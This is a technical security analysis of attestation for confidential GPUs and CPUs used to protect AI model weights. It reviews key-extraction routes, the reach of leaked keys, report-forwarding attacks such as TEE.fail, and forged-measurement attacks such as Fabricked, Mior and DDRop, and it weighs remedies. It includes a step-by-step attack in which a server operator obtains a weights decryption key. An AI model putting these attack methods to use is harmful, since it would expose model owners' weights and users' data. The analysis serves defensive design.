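They needed a $12 flash programmer and a $30 microcontroller, which they connected to the processor's voltage regulator. The microcontroller monitored traffic to the flash chip to time the voltage drop and detect whether it had worked. If it hadn't, the microcontroller restarted the machine and tried again. On a Zen 3 processor, the newest they tested, about one attempt in 775 succeeded once they had found good settings. The average wait for a success was 46.5 minutes, after less than four hours of preparation.

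The researchers' firmware copied out the secrets from which the chip derives its signing keys. AMD had tried to limit the damage from this kind of theft by tying the signing key to the firmware version. The chip starts with a secret for version 255, the highest possible, and hashes it until it reaches the version it is running:

secret for version v − 1 = SHA-384(secret for version v)

Version 10 gets a secret produced by 245 successive hashes. A thief with that secret can hash it once more to get the secret for version 9, but cannot reverse the hash to get the one for version 11. Updating to version 11 should therefore lock the thief out. The real scheme repeats this for several parts of the firmware, each with its own version number.

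The weakness was that the boot ROM read the version number from the firmware it was about to start. The researchers labelled their own firmware version 255, and the ROM gave it secrets from which they could derive the signing key for every version. To prove it, they published signatures that anyone can check against AMD's public keys. AMD acknowledged the findings but made no official statement about the attack.

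In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), researchers obtained the same kind of secret from Zen 3 server processors without touching the hardware. They exploited a flaw in how the security processor decrypts its firmware to run their own code on it, then exploited a flaw in the fuse controller, the circuit that controls read access to the fuses. AMD's secret was also stored in fuses, but that did not protect it once an attacker could run code on a processor connected to the fuses.

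The lesson probably applies to NVIDIA's attestation key, which also depends on measurements the GPU takes at startup. An attacker who gained control before the GPU took those measurements might be able to substitute the measurements of approved firmware and derive the matching key, though nobody has shown this on a GPU.

### Which extraction routes might work on a GPU

A brief search of research papers and the web in October 2026 found no public extraction of an identity key from an NVIDIA data-centre GPU, so none of the routes below is classed as demonstrated. The search would have missed any undisclosed theft, and few outsiders have studied these security processors in depth. A route is "plausible" if it has worked on a similar security processor or if the published design leaves room for it, and "unsupported" if there is no such evidence and the known design gives reasons to doubt it.

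| Route | Where it has worked | Against a GPU's identity key |
|---|---|---|
| Transient execution (leaks through instructions that the processor later discards) | Intel SGX | Unsupported |
| Interposer on the memory bus | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Unsupported |
| Boot or firmware flaw | AMD's security processor; by one claim, an older NVIDIA co-processor | Plausible |
| Fault injection | AMD's security processor; an NVIDIA Tegra chip | Plausible |
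| Probing on-package memory | No case found | Unsupported |
| Theft at manufacture | No case found | Plausible |

Transient execution attacks only work if the attacker's code runs on the same processor as the secret. Gu and colleagues cite cache attacks between programs on NVIDIA GPUs, but these generally assume that the attacker and the victim share the part of the GPU that runs customers' programs, and the DIK is not kept there.

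An interposer could record the PCIe traffic between the CPU and GPU, but the GPU does not need to send its private keys over that link. An observer also cannot exploit repeated ciphertexts, as WireTap and TEE.fail did, because the GPU's data-copying engines change an input to the encryption after every transfer.

A firmware flaw would be more serious because the attacker might not need physical access. NVIDIA says Blackwell never exposes the fused key to software, firmware or the host. If this is right, an attacker who took over a security processor could not copy the DIK, but might still make the hardware sign with it. A single DIK signature on a certificate for the attacker's own attestation key would be almost as useful to the attacker as the DIK itself.

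The same distinction arose with an older NVIDIA product, the Tegra chip in Nintendo's Switch console. The chip has a security co-processor called TSEC, in which authenticated boot firmware derived a key from a secret in the fuses, according to *how not to provide secure access to a secret*. *Je Ne Sais Quoi* (hexkyz and SciresM, 2021) describes an exploit of TSEC's Falcon microprocessor. In *Full key extraction of NVIDIA™ TSEC*, plutooo says that hexkyz and SciresM's attack gave full use of the encryption hardware without revealing its root keys, and claims to have extracted those as well. These attacks do not transfer directly to the H100, whose security processors use a different architecture, RISC-V, but they are evidence that an NVIDIA security processor can fail in this way.

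Fault injection has also worked on NVIDIA hardware. Researchers used voltage glitches to run their own code on the boot processor of the Tegra X2, a chip for vehicles, and read out its boot ROM and key material. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud list hardware countermeasures against fault injection among Hopper's features, but do not explain in their slides how these work or what attacks they have withstood. Boards with the extra Microchip security chip may be harder to attack, since two chips check the FSP's firmware. But a server's operator can restart a GPU thousands of times in private, as the AMD attack required.

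An attacker who probed the H100's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would be more likely to find model weights than the GPU's identity key. The key is in the fuses, so the attacker would find it, or a number that reveals it, only if the signing code had left one in HBM. The weights are there in plaintext while the model runs, because the H100 does not encrypt HBM. NVIDIA considers this memory safe from everyday physical attack tools because it is in the same package as the processor. To probe it, an attacker would have to open the package and reach very dense wiring, and Gu and colleagues warn of a high chance of destroying the chip.

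Newer GPUs may close that gap. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says that the Blackwell B100 encrypts HBM, but the GPU could not be tested for the paper because no cloud provider offered it in confidential mode. NVIDIA's overview of confidential computing on Blackwell mentions encryption on the links between GPUs but does not mention HBM encryption.

Theft at manufacture would bypass the chip's defences. NVIDIA says it burns the private key into the chip and keeps the public key, but it does not say whether the chip or factory equipment generates the private key. If factory equipment does, it holds a copy of each private key at least briefly, and someone who compromised it could collect keys from many GPUs. A thief who took the provisioner's signing key could certify identity keys for GPUs that do not exist, so they would not need any real GPU's key. There is no evidence that either kind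 of theft has happened, but outsiders have little means of checking.

### Why the Rowhammer attacks did not take a key

Two recent attacks on NVIDIA GPUs, which can look like counterexamples, use Rowhammer, a technique in which a program accesses the same rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. The Hacker News reported in July 2025 that University of Toronto researchers had used one of them, GPUHammer, to flip bits on GPUs such as the A6000 and cut an AI model's accuracy from 80 percent to less than 1 percent. NVIDIA advised customers to switch on error correction.

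*GPUBreach* (2026) went further by aiming the bit flips at page tables, which control what memory each program can use. By changing them, the researchers could read and write GPU memory at will. They used this to leak data and alter code, and then to gain higher privileges on the CPU, even with hardware limiting which parts of the CPU's memory a device could reach.

This attack seriously breaks isolation between programs, but it does not reach the identity key. Page tables control access to memory, and the DIK is stored in fuses that, according to the published design, only a security processor can read. The attack also targeted GPUs with GDDR6 memory, whereas the H100 uses HBM. The attacker must run a program on the victim's GPU, but in the running example the company's virtual machine has the GPU to itself. An attacker who gained the same access on a confidential GPU could read the weights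 directly from memory and would not need to forge a report.

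## What one leaked key could impersonate

NVIDIA burns a different device identity key (DIK) into every GPU, so a thief who extracts one learns nothing about the others. But the thief can copy the stolen key onto any number of ordinary computers. Each computer can then use it to certify its own attestation key and sign fresh reports with that key. All of them impersonate the same GPU, because the thief has only one device identity certificate.

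Whether the broker detects the impersonation depends on which results it checks. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* describes the fields that NVIDIA's verifier returns, including an overall true-or-false result and the GPU's unique identifier. A broker that checks only the overall result accepts any genuine GPU whose report passes, so a thief with one leaked key can pass its check any number of times.

In the running example, the thief also needs a valid CPU report, because the broker encrypts the decryption key for the CVM. Someone who also has a stolen PCK can forge both reports on an ordinary computer. A server's operator might need only the GPU key, because they could run the company's approved software in a genuine CVM and attach a counterfeit GPU to it. The host controls which devices are attached to a CVM, and Gu and colleagues assume that an attacker can detach GPUs and move them between CVMs.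 If the driver accepted the counterfeit, the two would negotiate session keys, and the approved software would then send the weights encrypted with keys that the operator knows. The counterfeit would have to imitate an H100's startup and its exchanges with the driver, which is a large engineering task that nobody is known to have attempted.

Impersonation is easier when a relying party checks only the GPU. Intel's Trust Authority service offers such a check, and a leaked GPU key would be enough to obtain a valid token from it.

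### How far each key reaches

There is no public evidence that anyone has stolen any of the keys below, so the consequences are inferences from how the checks work.

| Leaked key | What a thief could forge | How far it reaches | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation key | Reports from one GPU, under a certificate that identifies its firmware | One identity, on any number of machines | The same identity in two places, or an outdated firmware identifier |
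| Device identity key (DIK) | Attestation certificates for one GPU, with any firmware identifier, and reports under them | One identity, on any number of machines | The same identity in two places |
| Intermediate authority's key (provisioner or model) | Identity certificates for GPUs that do not exist | Any number of identities under that authority | A public key that is missing from NVIDIA's records or the owner's list |
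| Root key | Whole certificate chains | Any number of identities, for every product under that root | A public key that is missing from NVIDIA's records or the owner's list |
| Firmware-signing key | Malicious firmware that genuine GPUs will start | Every GPU that accepts the key, if the thief can install the firmware on it | Measurements that do not match the manifest |
| RIM-signing key | A manifest that lists bad measurements as good | Every verifier that receives the false manifest | A difference from an earlier copy of the manifest |

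### Whether a firmware update contains a leaked attestation key

A firmware update can limit the damage from a leaked attestation key, but only if the relying party also stops accepting the old firmware. The updated GPU should derive a new attestation key, but the thief still has the old key and its certificate, and the DIK's signature on that certificate remains valid.

The verifier therefore needs a way to detect that the old key belongs to old firmware, and NVIDIA's certificates provide one. According to NVIDIA, the verifier checks whether the firmware identifier (FWID) in the certificate matches the one in the report. The current version of the results has a separate field for this check, while the two earlier versions included it in the certificate chain check. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists error 4016 for a mismatch.

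Suppose version 1 of the firmware leaks the attestation key and version 2 fixes the flaw. The thief's certificate contains version 1's identifier, which the thief cannot change without the DIK. If the thief's report contains version 2's identifier, it does not match the certificate and the check fails.

The thief could instead admit to running version 1. The identifiers then match, and the verifier compares the measurements, which the thief can copy from a genuine report, with the manifest for version 1. NVIDIA's results include the driver and VBIOS versions as text, but no field shows whether they meet a minimum. Unless NVIDIA has revoked the old manifest, the broker itself has to refuse version 1.

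A third possibility is a mixed report, with version 1's identifier but version 2's measurements in all the other fields. This passes the comparison with the certificate. To catch it, the verifier also needs the correct identifier for version 2. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* includes the identifier among the reference values for network cards, so a verifier could detect a mixed report from one of those cards. NVIDIA's guide to the GPU results does not specify whether the GPU manifests include it too.

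The update also has to change firmware that affects the attestation key. Gu and colleagues say that the GPU mixes its fused secret with "specific firmware measurements", but they don't list them. If an update doesn't change any of those measurements, the GPU will derive the same key as before, and the leaked copy will still match it.

A firmware change makes a certificate unusable on the device by changing the key, but reverting to the old firmware can also restore the old key, and the certificate then works again. The Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, explains this in a draft specification with contributors from NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Broadcom. To end a certificate permanently, the issuer has to revoke it.

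None of these precautions helps if the DIK leaks, because the thief can use it to certify a new attestation key with version 2's identifier, and every field will then match.

### Keys that can create new GPUs

A thief with the provisioner's key could give every invented GPU its own identity, so a broker looking for duplicates would find none.

The thief could also issue a certificate with a real GPU's identifier and a different public key. A broker that keeps a list of identifiers might accept it, but one that lists the GPUs' public keys would not. NVIDIA's guide describes the identifier only as a "Universal Entity Id", so an owner planning to rely on it should find out how NVIDIA ties it to the key.

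NVIDIA could in principle recognise these forgeries, because it keeps the public key of every GPU it makes. Its certificate status service can return "good", "revoked" or "unknown", and an invented GPU would fail if the service returned "unknown" for any certificate that NVIDIA never issued. But such services may return "good" for any certificate that nobody has revoked. They also identify a certificate by its issuer and serial number, so a thief could reuse the serial number of a genuine one.

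Makers can divide the power to certify devices among several keys. For the switch trays that connect GPUs in its large systems, NVIDIA (2026) describes a root, an intermediate authority kept at its headquarters, and several authorities at each factory. NVIDIA's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* lists four such issuing authorities for one model of switch tray. This division does not limit how many identities a thief could invent with one factory authority's key, but NVIDIA could revoke that authority without invalidating the certificates issued by the others.

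With the root key, a thief could also create new intermediate authorities. Checking against the verifier's own copy of the root certificate would not reveal the forgery, because the forged chain would end at the real root. NVIDIA uses a separate root for manifests, so the thief could not change which measurements count as good, but they would not need to, because they could copy a sound GPU's measurements into their reports.

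### Keys that approve firmware and measurements

A thief could use the firmware-signing key, which does not sign reports, to make genuine GPUs start malicious firmware. The GPU should measure that firmware, and the measurements should then not match the manifest. But, as with a firmware flaw, the malicious code might falsify the measurements or make the GPU certify an attestation key for the thief. Each GPU the thief could get hold of would then become another leaked identity, so this one signing key might lead to the theft of many device keys.

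People have misused material stolen from NVIDIA before. *Nvidia's stolen data is being used to disguise malware as GPU drivers* (Wickens) describes one case, which involved drivers, not GPU firmware or identity keys.

A stolen RIM-signing key would let an attacker change the measurements the verifier expects. Combined with the firmware-signing key, it would let malicious firmware on a genuine GPU pass as approved. The RIM-signing key might also be useful alone. A GPU in developer mode, which turns off its protections, normally has measurements that do not match the manifest, but a false manifest could list them as good. NVIDIA's results have a separate field for whether debugging is on, so a broker that reads this field might still notice.

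The thief must also get the false manifest to the verifier. NVIDIA describes its manifest service as the single authoritative source for its GPUs, so a false manifest placed there could reach every customer. Outside the service, the thief would have to deliver the manifest to each verifier separately. NVIDIA's local verifier can read a manifest from a file, so whoever supplies that file could supply a false one.

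NVIDIA divides the signing of manifests for its networking products among a root, an authority for each product, and a signer below each authority. A thief who stole one product's signer key could forge manifests for that product but not for the others.

### How Intel's group signatures hid duplicates

SGX's original attestation scheme, Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), made copied keys hard to detect by design. Each CPU has its own private key, but all CPUs in a group share one public key, so a verifier can confirm that some member of the group signed a report. In anonymous mode, nobody, including Intel, can tell which member signed or whether two signatures came from the same CPU.

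This protected people's privacy when SGX was in personal computers, because a website that requested attestation could not use it to track a particular machine. But the same anonymity protects a thief, who can use one stolen key to produce any number of reports that appear to come from different members of the group. Van Schaik and colleagues, who extracted EPID keys in the SGAxe attack, say that a group contains millions of CPUs.

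The researchers show the consequences with Town Crier, a service that fetches data from websites for programs on the Ethereum blockchain. It runs in SGX so that its operator cannot alter the data. To guard against one compromised machine, a program can ask several machines and take the majority answer. In anonymous mode, a thief with one key can impersonate every machine in the vote.

EPID also has a pseudonymous mode, which lets a relying party recognise repeated signatures from the same machine. Intel recommended these linkable signatures by default, so the relying party could avoid the problem by giving up some privacy.

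NVIDIA gives every GPU a unique device certificate, so a broker can recognise a GPU it has seen before, count how many different ones it has served, and refuse any that are not on its list. The drawback is that others can recognise the GPU too. Two customers who compare records can tell that they rented the same one. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* says that each request to the status service identifies the certificate in question, so NVIDIA can see when someone checks a particular GPU. This usually matters little to the owner of model weights, because the machine belongs to a data centre and its identity reveals little about any person.

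### Detecting the same identity twice

The broker can see the same identity twice without any theft, because a GPU attests again after a restart and a cloud operator may move it from one customer's virtual machine to another's. A stronger sign of theft would be one GPU appearing beside two different CPUs at the same time. To look for this, the broker has to record which identities it has served and when.

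Duplicates are easiest to find within a single request. Many AI servers have eight GPUs, and each should have its own identity. If a thief used one DIK to imitate all eight, the broker would receive the same identifier eight times. It would detect the duplicates only if it compared identifiers across the reports instead of checking each report separately. The thief could avoid sending duplicates by imitating a server with one GPU, if the broker accepts such servers.

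Duplicates are harder to detect across companies, because if a thief uses the same identity to deceive two owners, each owner's broker receives it only once. NVIDIA is better placed to notice, since verifiers for many customers query its services about the same certificates, but the results have no field for flagging a duplicated identity. An owner who finds a duplicate can report the compromise to NVIDIA through a page in its index of device certificates (NVIDIA, 2023).

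An operator who extracts the DIK from their own GPU can avoid creating a duplicate identity by switching that GPU off and attesting from a fake machine in its place. The broker then sees the identity in only one place. Detecting duplicates limits how widely a thief can use a key, but the owner loses the weights the first time the broker releases them to a fake machine.

An attacker who impersonated one machine could also compromise a system that Signal planned, in which a group of SGX machines would limit how often anyone could guess a user's password. The machines would use attestation to verify one another, and the software that coordinated them was designed on the assumption that all of them would follow its rules. Van Schaik and colleagues point out that the attacker could become the group's leader, remove the limit and lie to users.

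### How the risk grows with the number of accepted GPUs

A broker that accepts any genuine GPU depends on every one of them keeping its key secret, including GPUs that the company has never rented. If each accepted GPU has the same chance p of leaking its key, and the leaks are independent, the chance that at least one of N GPUs leaks is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

The expression in brackets is the chance that one GPU's key stays secret. Raising it to the power N gives the chance that all N keys do.

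Suppose, for illustration, that p is one in a million. Nobody has measured the real figure. The chance of at least one leak is then about 1 percent among 10,000 accepted GPUs and about 63 percent among a million, even though each GPU is equally secure in both cases.

Assuming independence makes a short list look better than it is, because a design flaw could expose the keys of a whole generation at once, as happened with SGX. The last column below adds an invented 1 percent chance of such a flaw.

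| Accepted GPUs | Chance of at least one leak, independent leaks only | With a 1 percent chance of a shared flaw as well |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 percent | 1.01 percent |
| 10,000 | 1.0 percent | 2.0 percent |
| 1,000,000 | 63.2 percent | 63.6 percent |

Cutting the list from a million GPUs to 100 removes almost all the risk from independent leaks, but it doesn't reduce the risk from the shared flaw, so the total risk never falls below 1 percent.

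If a broker accepts any genuine H100, an attacker can choose which one to attack. They can buy one secondhand, work on it for months and damage several others while learning to extract the key. A list of accepted GPUs takes away that choice, because the attacker then needs the key of a particular GPU, which someone else may be guarding.

### What a narrow list of accepted GPUs gains

The company in the running example could record the public identity key of each GPU it rents and set its broker to reject all others. A key stolen from any other GPU would then be useless against this company. The broker would also reject an invented GPU, even if the thief had NVIDIA's root key, because the GPU's public key would not be on the list. The company also knows how many GPUs it has rented and when they should be running, so it could more easily notice an unexpected attestation.

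Someone has to keep the list up to date, because operators replace faulty GPUs and NVIDIA advises customers to replace any device with a revoked certificate in its chain. If the operator can add replacements without an independent check, it can add a GPU whose key it has already stolen.

The company could issue its own certificates instead of using a list. The Open Compute Project's draft describes how a customer can certify a device's key and then have verifiers trust the customer's root instead of the maker's. The customer relies on the maker's certificates when enrolling a device, but a later theft of the maker's keys does not affect devices already enrolled. The draft allows several issuers, including a tenant who leases the device. This matters because the company does not trust the operator to issue certificates for it.

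The same draft offers some protection against theft in the supply chain. Some devices can derive a second identity key from the factory's secret and a random value that the buyer sets in the fuses after delivery. If the customer certifies this second key, a thief who copied only the factory's secret cannot derive it. NVIDIA says its BlueField-3 network card has space for customers' certificate chains, but that is not evidence that its GPUs do. The draft is unfinished, and its section on confidential computing is blank.

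A list and a private certificate both fail if the key of an accepted GPU leaks. In the running example, the operator physically possesses every GPU on the list. If it can extract a key from one of them, the copied key will pass the same checks as the original. The operator could also forward a report from an accepted GPU to a different machine without extracting a key.

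## Passing a GPU check with another machine's report

An attacker can pass a GPU check without a stolen GPU key if they can get a genuine GPU to sign a report for them. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this in TEE.fail by forging the CPU's report with the key they had taken from an Intel processor and presenting an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own.

In the running example, the attacker could be the server's operator, with a stolen PCK and the use of a genuine H100 in some other machine. The attack would go like this:

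1. The operator contacts the broker, which sends a nonce.
2. On an ordinary computer, the operator uses the stolen PCK to forge a CPU report claiming that the approved CVM is running. It contains the nonce and the operator's own public key.
3. The operator sends the same nonce to the machine with the genuine H100 and requests a GPU report.
4. The H100 signs a fresh report. Everything in it is true: the chip is genuine, its firmware matches NVIDIA's manifest and confidential mode is on.
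5. The operator forwards this report to the broker along with the forged one. Both signatures verify, the nonces match and the measurements are as expected.
6. The broker encrypts the decryption key with the operator's public key and sends it over.

The encrypted weights are already on the operator's server, so the operator can now decrypt them and run the model without any protection. An outsider would also have to obtain the encrypted files. The H100 never receives the weights, and its keys stay secret, so NVIDIA has no stolen key to revoke.

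### The two applications that Chuang and colleagues attacked

The researchers tested the attack on two applications built with dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running packaged applications in TDX with few code changes. One hosts Jupyter notebooks, which let people write and run code in a web browser, and the other is a front end for a large language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while their workloads ran without any TEE protection.

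In these cases, the applications' users were at risk. A user who checked the attestation before uploading a notebook or typing a prompt would have seen a valid result, and the operator could have read whatever they sent. CyberInsider reports that the attack exposed users' data in plaintext. Chuang and colleagues say that forged TDX reports break the guarantees of every application that relies on dstack, with or without a GPU.

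The researchers did not take a frontier model's weights, and there is no public evidence that anyone has done so by this method. The method would probably also work against a key broker. This is an inference, but a small one, because the broker in the running example makes the same kind of decision as the users of those two applications, from the same kinds of evidence.

A list of accepted GPUs would not stop the operator, who has the rented GPUs and can request a report from one of them. A list of accepted CPUs would block a PCK stolen from another server, but not one the operator extracted from the rented server.

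### Why a fresh report can come from anywhere

The nonce is supposed to stop an attacker from reusing an old report, since a report that contains it must be newer than the broker's request. But the nonce doesn't show which machine the report came from.

Leaving out the less important fields, the two reports look like this:

CPU report = signature over (nonce, CVM measurements, CVM's public key)

GPU report = signature over (nonce, GPU measurements)

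The CPU and GPU reports have only the nonce in common. The broker supplied it, and anyone who receives it can copy it to another machine. The GPU report doesn't identify a particular CVM or CPU, so the broker can't tell whether the GPU is attached to the machine that the CPU report describes.

The CPU report contains a public key from the CVM, so an attacker gains nothing by forwarding a genuine report from someone else's CVM. The broker would encrypt the decryption key for that CVM, and the attacker couldn't read it. Forwarding a GPU report is useful because the broker doesn't send the GPU anything.

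One partial repair is to make the GPU's nonce depend on the CVM:

GPU nonce = hash(broker's nonce, CVM's public key)

A GPU report made for one CVM would then fail the check if an attacker presented it with another CVM's report. This stops an attacker who has only intercepted somebody else's GPU report. But the GPU signs whatever nonce the software beside it supplies, so the operator in the example can still pass the check by computing the hash with their own public key and sending the result to the H100 in step 3.

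An attacker might not need to own or rent a GPU. A service that runs on confidential GPUs may give its customers GPU reports so that they can check the service. If it lets customers choose the nonce, an attacker could pose as a customer and get a report with the nonce they need.

### What the encrypted CPU-to-GPU session protects

NVIDIA's driver and the GPU encrypt the traffic between them, which ties the CPU and GPU together if the CVM is genuine and runs the approved software. The approved driver checks the GPU's certificate and negotiates session keys with that GPU, and the CVM then encrypts the weights with those keys before sending them. The operator could relay the encrypted traffic to a GPU in another building but still couldn't read it.

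In the forged case, there is no approved driver. The attacker's software receives the decryption key and doesn't have to open a session with any GPU. The broker can't detect this because it has no access to the session or its keys. Only the CPU report indicates that the weights will go to a protected GPU, because it describes software that would send them there.

Asad and Grunseid write that the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation chain validates. In a genuine CVM, this keeps weights away from a GPU that has failed its check. But the CPU side runs the check and then sets the GPU to its ready state, so this safeguard doesn't protect against an attacker who controls the CPU side.

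The session also gives little protection if the CVM is genuine but the host can read its secrets. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes one such attack, Skyfall, by researchers at ETH Zurich and Google. They made an AMD SEV-SNP virtual machine fail to start, then read what it had left in the processor's cache. This gave them the machine's register values (the numbers the processor is working on) and, from a test machine, a disk-encryption key. They had changed the test machine's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers, but they say a real attacker could step through an unmodified kernel until the key appeared. In the running example, a similar attack could take the weights' decryption key after a truthful attestation.

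### False reports from CPUs that keep their keys

TEE.fail needed a stolen key to forge a CPU report. Three attacks published in 2026 instead make a genuine CPU sign a false report with its own key, which never leaves the chip.

| | Fabricked | Mior | DDRop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | AMD SEV-SNP | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX, with more limited effects on SEV-SNP |
| Access needed | Control of the host's software and boot firmware | Control of the hypervisor and boot firmware, plus a plug-in card | Control of the host's software and boot firmware, plus one brief visit to install an interposer |
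| Reported success | 100 percent | All 1,000 attempts to read and write a virtual machine's memory | 100 percent for the basic step; 50 percent per attempt to switch on debugging |
| Fix | Firmware update | Firmware dated August 2026, with a further update planned for December | No simple software fix |

Fabricked and Mior both exploit how AMD's processors start up. SEV-SNP uses the Reverse Map Table to record who owns each page of memory and what they may do with it. AMD's security processor fills in this table during startup. Its writes travel over the Infinity Fabric, the network inside the chip that connects processors, memory and devices. The server's boot firmware helps configure this network's routes, and in this design the operator controls that firmware.

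*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack that redirects traffic on the fabric so that the security processor wrongly treats the system as correctly initialised. The attacker can then read and write a victim's memory and forge attestation reports. Tom's Hardware reports that the researchers disclosed the attack in April and describe it as fully deterministic, meaning it doesn't depend on lucky timing.

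Mior found another way to corrupt the same table, which the researchers say is unrelated to Fabricked and its fix. They redirected the security processor's writes to the memory of a graphics card they controlled. They believe the security processor reads the values back to check them, and the card could return the right ones. Startup therefore finished without errors, but part of the real table remained uninitialised, including the entry that protects the table itself.

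The hypervisor could then change the table's protections. In one test, the team switched on debugging for a confidential virtual machine that had it disabled, then used the security processor's debug commands to read and write the machine's memory. In another, they copied the measurement of a harmless virtual machine into a malicious one, so the security processor signed reports that described the harmless software. Both tests worked with AMD's ciphertext-hiding feature switched on.

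*Mior* (2026) describes the attack as software-only, although it needs a card in one of the server's PCIe slots. An operator of AI servers could easily find such a card. NVIDIA's confidential mode should stop the host from using a protected GPU's memory for the attack, but the operator could presumably use a different card or a GPU with the mode switched off.

The Hacker News reports that the team ran Mior on a single Zen 5 processor. The researchers consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected but had no set-up for changing the boot firmware on those chips. They also note that AMD's threat model for SEV-SNP explicitly distrusts the boot firmware. AMD therefore can't dismiss Mior as out of scope the way it dismisses attacks that need physical access.

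*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses an interposer to drop writes to DDR5 memory. The attacker needs physical access to install the interposer, which takes minutes, and does the rest in software. The parts cost $159 per device when ordered for ten devices, excluding labour and research. TEE.fail's equipment had to slow the memory down to record its traffic, but DDRop's interposer runs at full speed.

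Commands to DDR5 memory carry a parity bit, a simple check for transmission errors. The interposer causes a parity error in a write command, and the memory module discards the write. The interposer also blocks the module's alert, so the processor doesn't detect the failure. The old ciphertext stays in memory and still decrypts properly because the encryption doesn't check whether data is current.

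On an Intel server, this lets the attacker control the page tables that determine which physical memory each CVM can reach. Intel's trusted firmware keeps these tables encrypted and clears each new page of them by writing empty entries. DDRop drops those writes, so the page keeps its old contents, which the attacker has prepared so that they decrypt into entries of the attacker's choice. The attacker's own CVM can then reach any address in the server's memory.

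De Meulemeester and colleagues used this access in two ways. The first was to switch on debugging in a victim's CVM. The victim's settings are encrypted under a different key from the attacker's, so whatever the attacker writes there decrypts to noise, and the debug flag has an even chance of ending up on. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1/2)ⁿ

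For ten attempts, this is about 99.9 percent. The host can then copy the victim's memory in plaintext and put the original ciphertext back. The victim's CVM keeps running, and its attestation status does not change.

The second way was to forge a measurement. The attacker starts a CVM with any software and uses the altered page tables to reach the firmware's record of that CVM. The record is encrypted under that CVM's key, so the attacker can write anything to it. The researchers replaced the launch measurement with that of a legitimate program, and Intel's firmware then returned a valid report containing the false measurement.

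TDX's default protection stops neither attack. A stronger mode, cryptographic integrity, detects tampering by someone using a different key, which prevents the attack on another customer's CVM. It does not stop an attacker from forging the measurement, because the attacker changes that record under the correct key. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, Intel and AMD acknowledge the findings but place the attack outside their threat models because it needs physical access.

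An operator could combine a forged measurement with the GPU already in the rented server. They would start a malicious virtual machine, attach the GPU and give the machine the measurement the company expects. The CPU would sign a report containing that measurement and the machine's public key, and the GPU would sign an accurate report of its own. Both chips would be on the company's lists, and the broker would release the key to the malicious machine. The researchers aimed these attacks at CPUs, so their use against weights on a confidential GPU is an inference.

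An attacker can copy a stolen key to any number of computers, but can forge a measurement only on a machine they have attacked and still control. If the attacker forged the measurement without stealing a key, revoking the key is of little use to the owner. For Fabricked and Mior, the broker can refuse machines without the fixed firmware, provided the fix changes a version number that the broker can check. The broker has no equivalent rule for DDRop.

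### Diverted network connections

A client that connects to a confidential server over a network faces a similar problem. TLS, the protocol behind secure web connections, lets the client check that the server holds the private key for a particular name. In attested TLS, the server also sends an attestation report so that the client can check which software it is running. The client needs to check that the report comes from the same machine as the connection. Otherwise an attacker can answer the connection on an unattested computer, forward a report from a genuine TEE, and receive the client's data.

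Sardar's 2026 work on this kind of diversion tested seven ways of binding a report to a connection. The public catalogue of vulnerabilities lists a related flaw as CVE-2026-33697. How well a binding works depends on what the report contains.

If the report contains only the client's nonce, an attacker can forward it, as with the GPU. If it contains the server's long-lived public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key. But operators sometimes install the same private key on many servers, and an attacker who obtained a copy from any of them could answer the client's connection while forwarding a report from another server.

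A stronger binding uses a value that both ends of a connection compute from that connection's secrets. Suppose a client connects to an attacker, who opens a second connection to a genuine TEE. The two connections have different secrets and so produce different values. The TEE's report contains the value for the second connection, which doesn't match the value the client computed, so the client's check fails.

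A leaked CPU key defeats this binding too, because instead of forwarding a genuine report, the attacker can forge one that contains the value from their own connection to the client.

The broker in the running example has some protection against diversion because it encrypts the decryption key with the public key in the CPU report, so someone who intercepted the message could not read it. Users who later send prompts to the model need a similar binding for their own connections, or the operator could divert their prompts even if the weights stayed secret.

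### Which remedies survive a leaked CPU key

Designers can connect the two chips more closely in several ways. The table compares three of them with a design that gives the decryption key directly to the GPU. The verdicts are inferred from how the designs work, because no one has publicly tested them against a leaked key.

| Remedy | What it adds if the CPU side is honest | With a leaked CPU key | With a forged measurement on a genuine CPU |
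|---|---|---|---|
| One combined result for both reports | The owner can't overlook one of the checks | Fails | Fails |
| GPU session key bound into the CPU report | The broker learns which GPU the CVM is using | Fails, although the attacker now needs a live session with a genuine GPU | Fails |
| Trusted device assignment (TDISP, TDX Connect) | The CPU's trusted firmware ties the GPU to the CVM | Fails | Fails |
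| Decryption key released directly to the GPU | The CPU never has the key or the plaintext weights | Survives | Survives |

Intel's Trust Authority already offers a single signed token that covers both chips, which is convenient and prevents a careless owner from checking only one. But the token shows only that the service accepted two reports in the same request. An attacker with a leaked PCK can submit a forged quote with a forwarded GPU report and receive a token validly signed by Intel.

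A closer connection would put a fingerprint of the GPU session into the CPU report. When the driver and the GPU set up their session, each sends the other some public values. The CVM could hash these values with its own public key and include the result:

value in the CPU report = hash(nonce, CVM's public key, public values of the GPU session)

The GPU would have to sign the same session values, so that the broker could match the two reports. If the CVM were honest, the broker would then know which GPU was going to receive the weights. An attacker could no longer use a report from a service that only hands out reports, because that report wouldn't match the attacker's session.

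Someone with a leaked CPU key can still get around this. They can attach a genuine GPU to a computer they control, or rent a confidential virtual machine and run their own software in it. Either way, they take part in setting up the session and know its public values, so they can forge a CPU report containing the hash that matches the GPU's report. The GPU could check the CPU's report before starting a session, but a report forged with the leaked key would pass that check as easily as it passes the broker's.

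The industry's longer-term plan is trusted device assignment. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) is a standard for attaching a device to a confidential virtual machine, and TDX Connect is Intel's support for it. Trusted firmware on the CPU authenticates the device, sets up encryption on the link and locks the device's configuration so the host can't change it. The virtual machine then checks the device's evidence. If it accepts the device, the device can read and write the virtual machine's protected memory directly.

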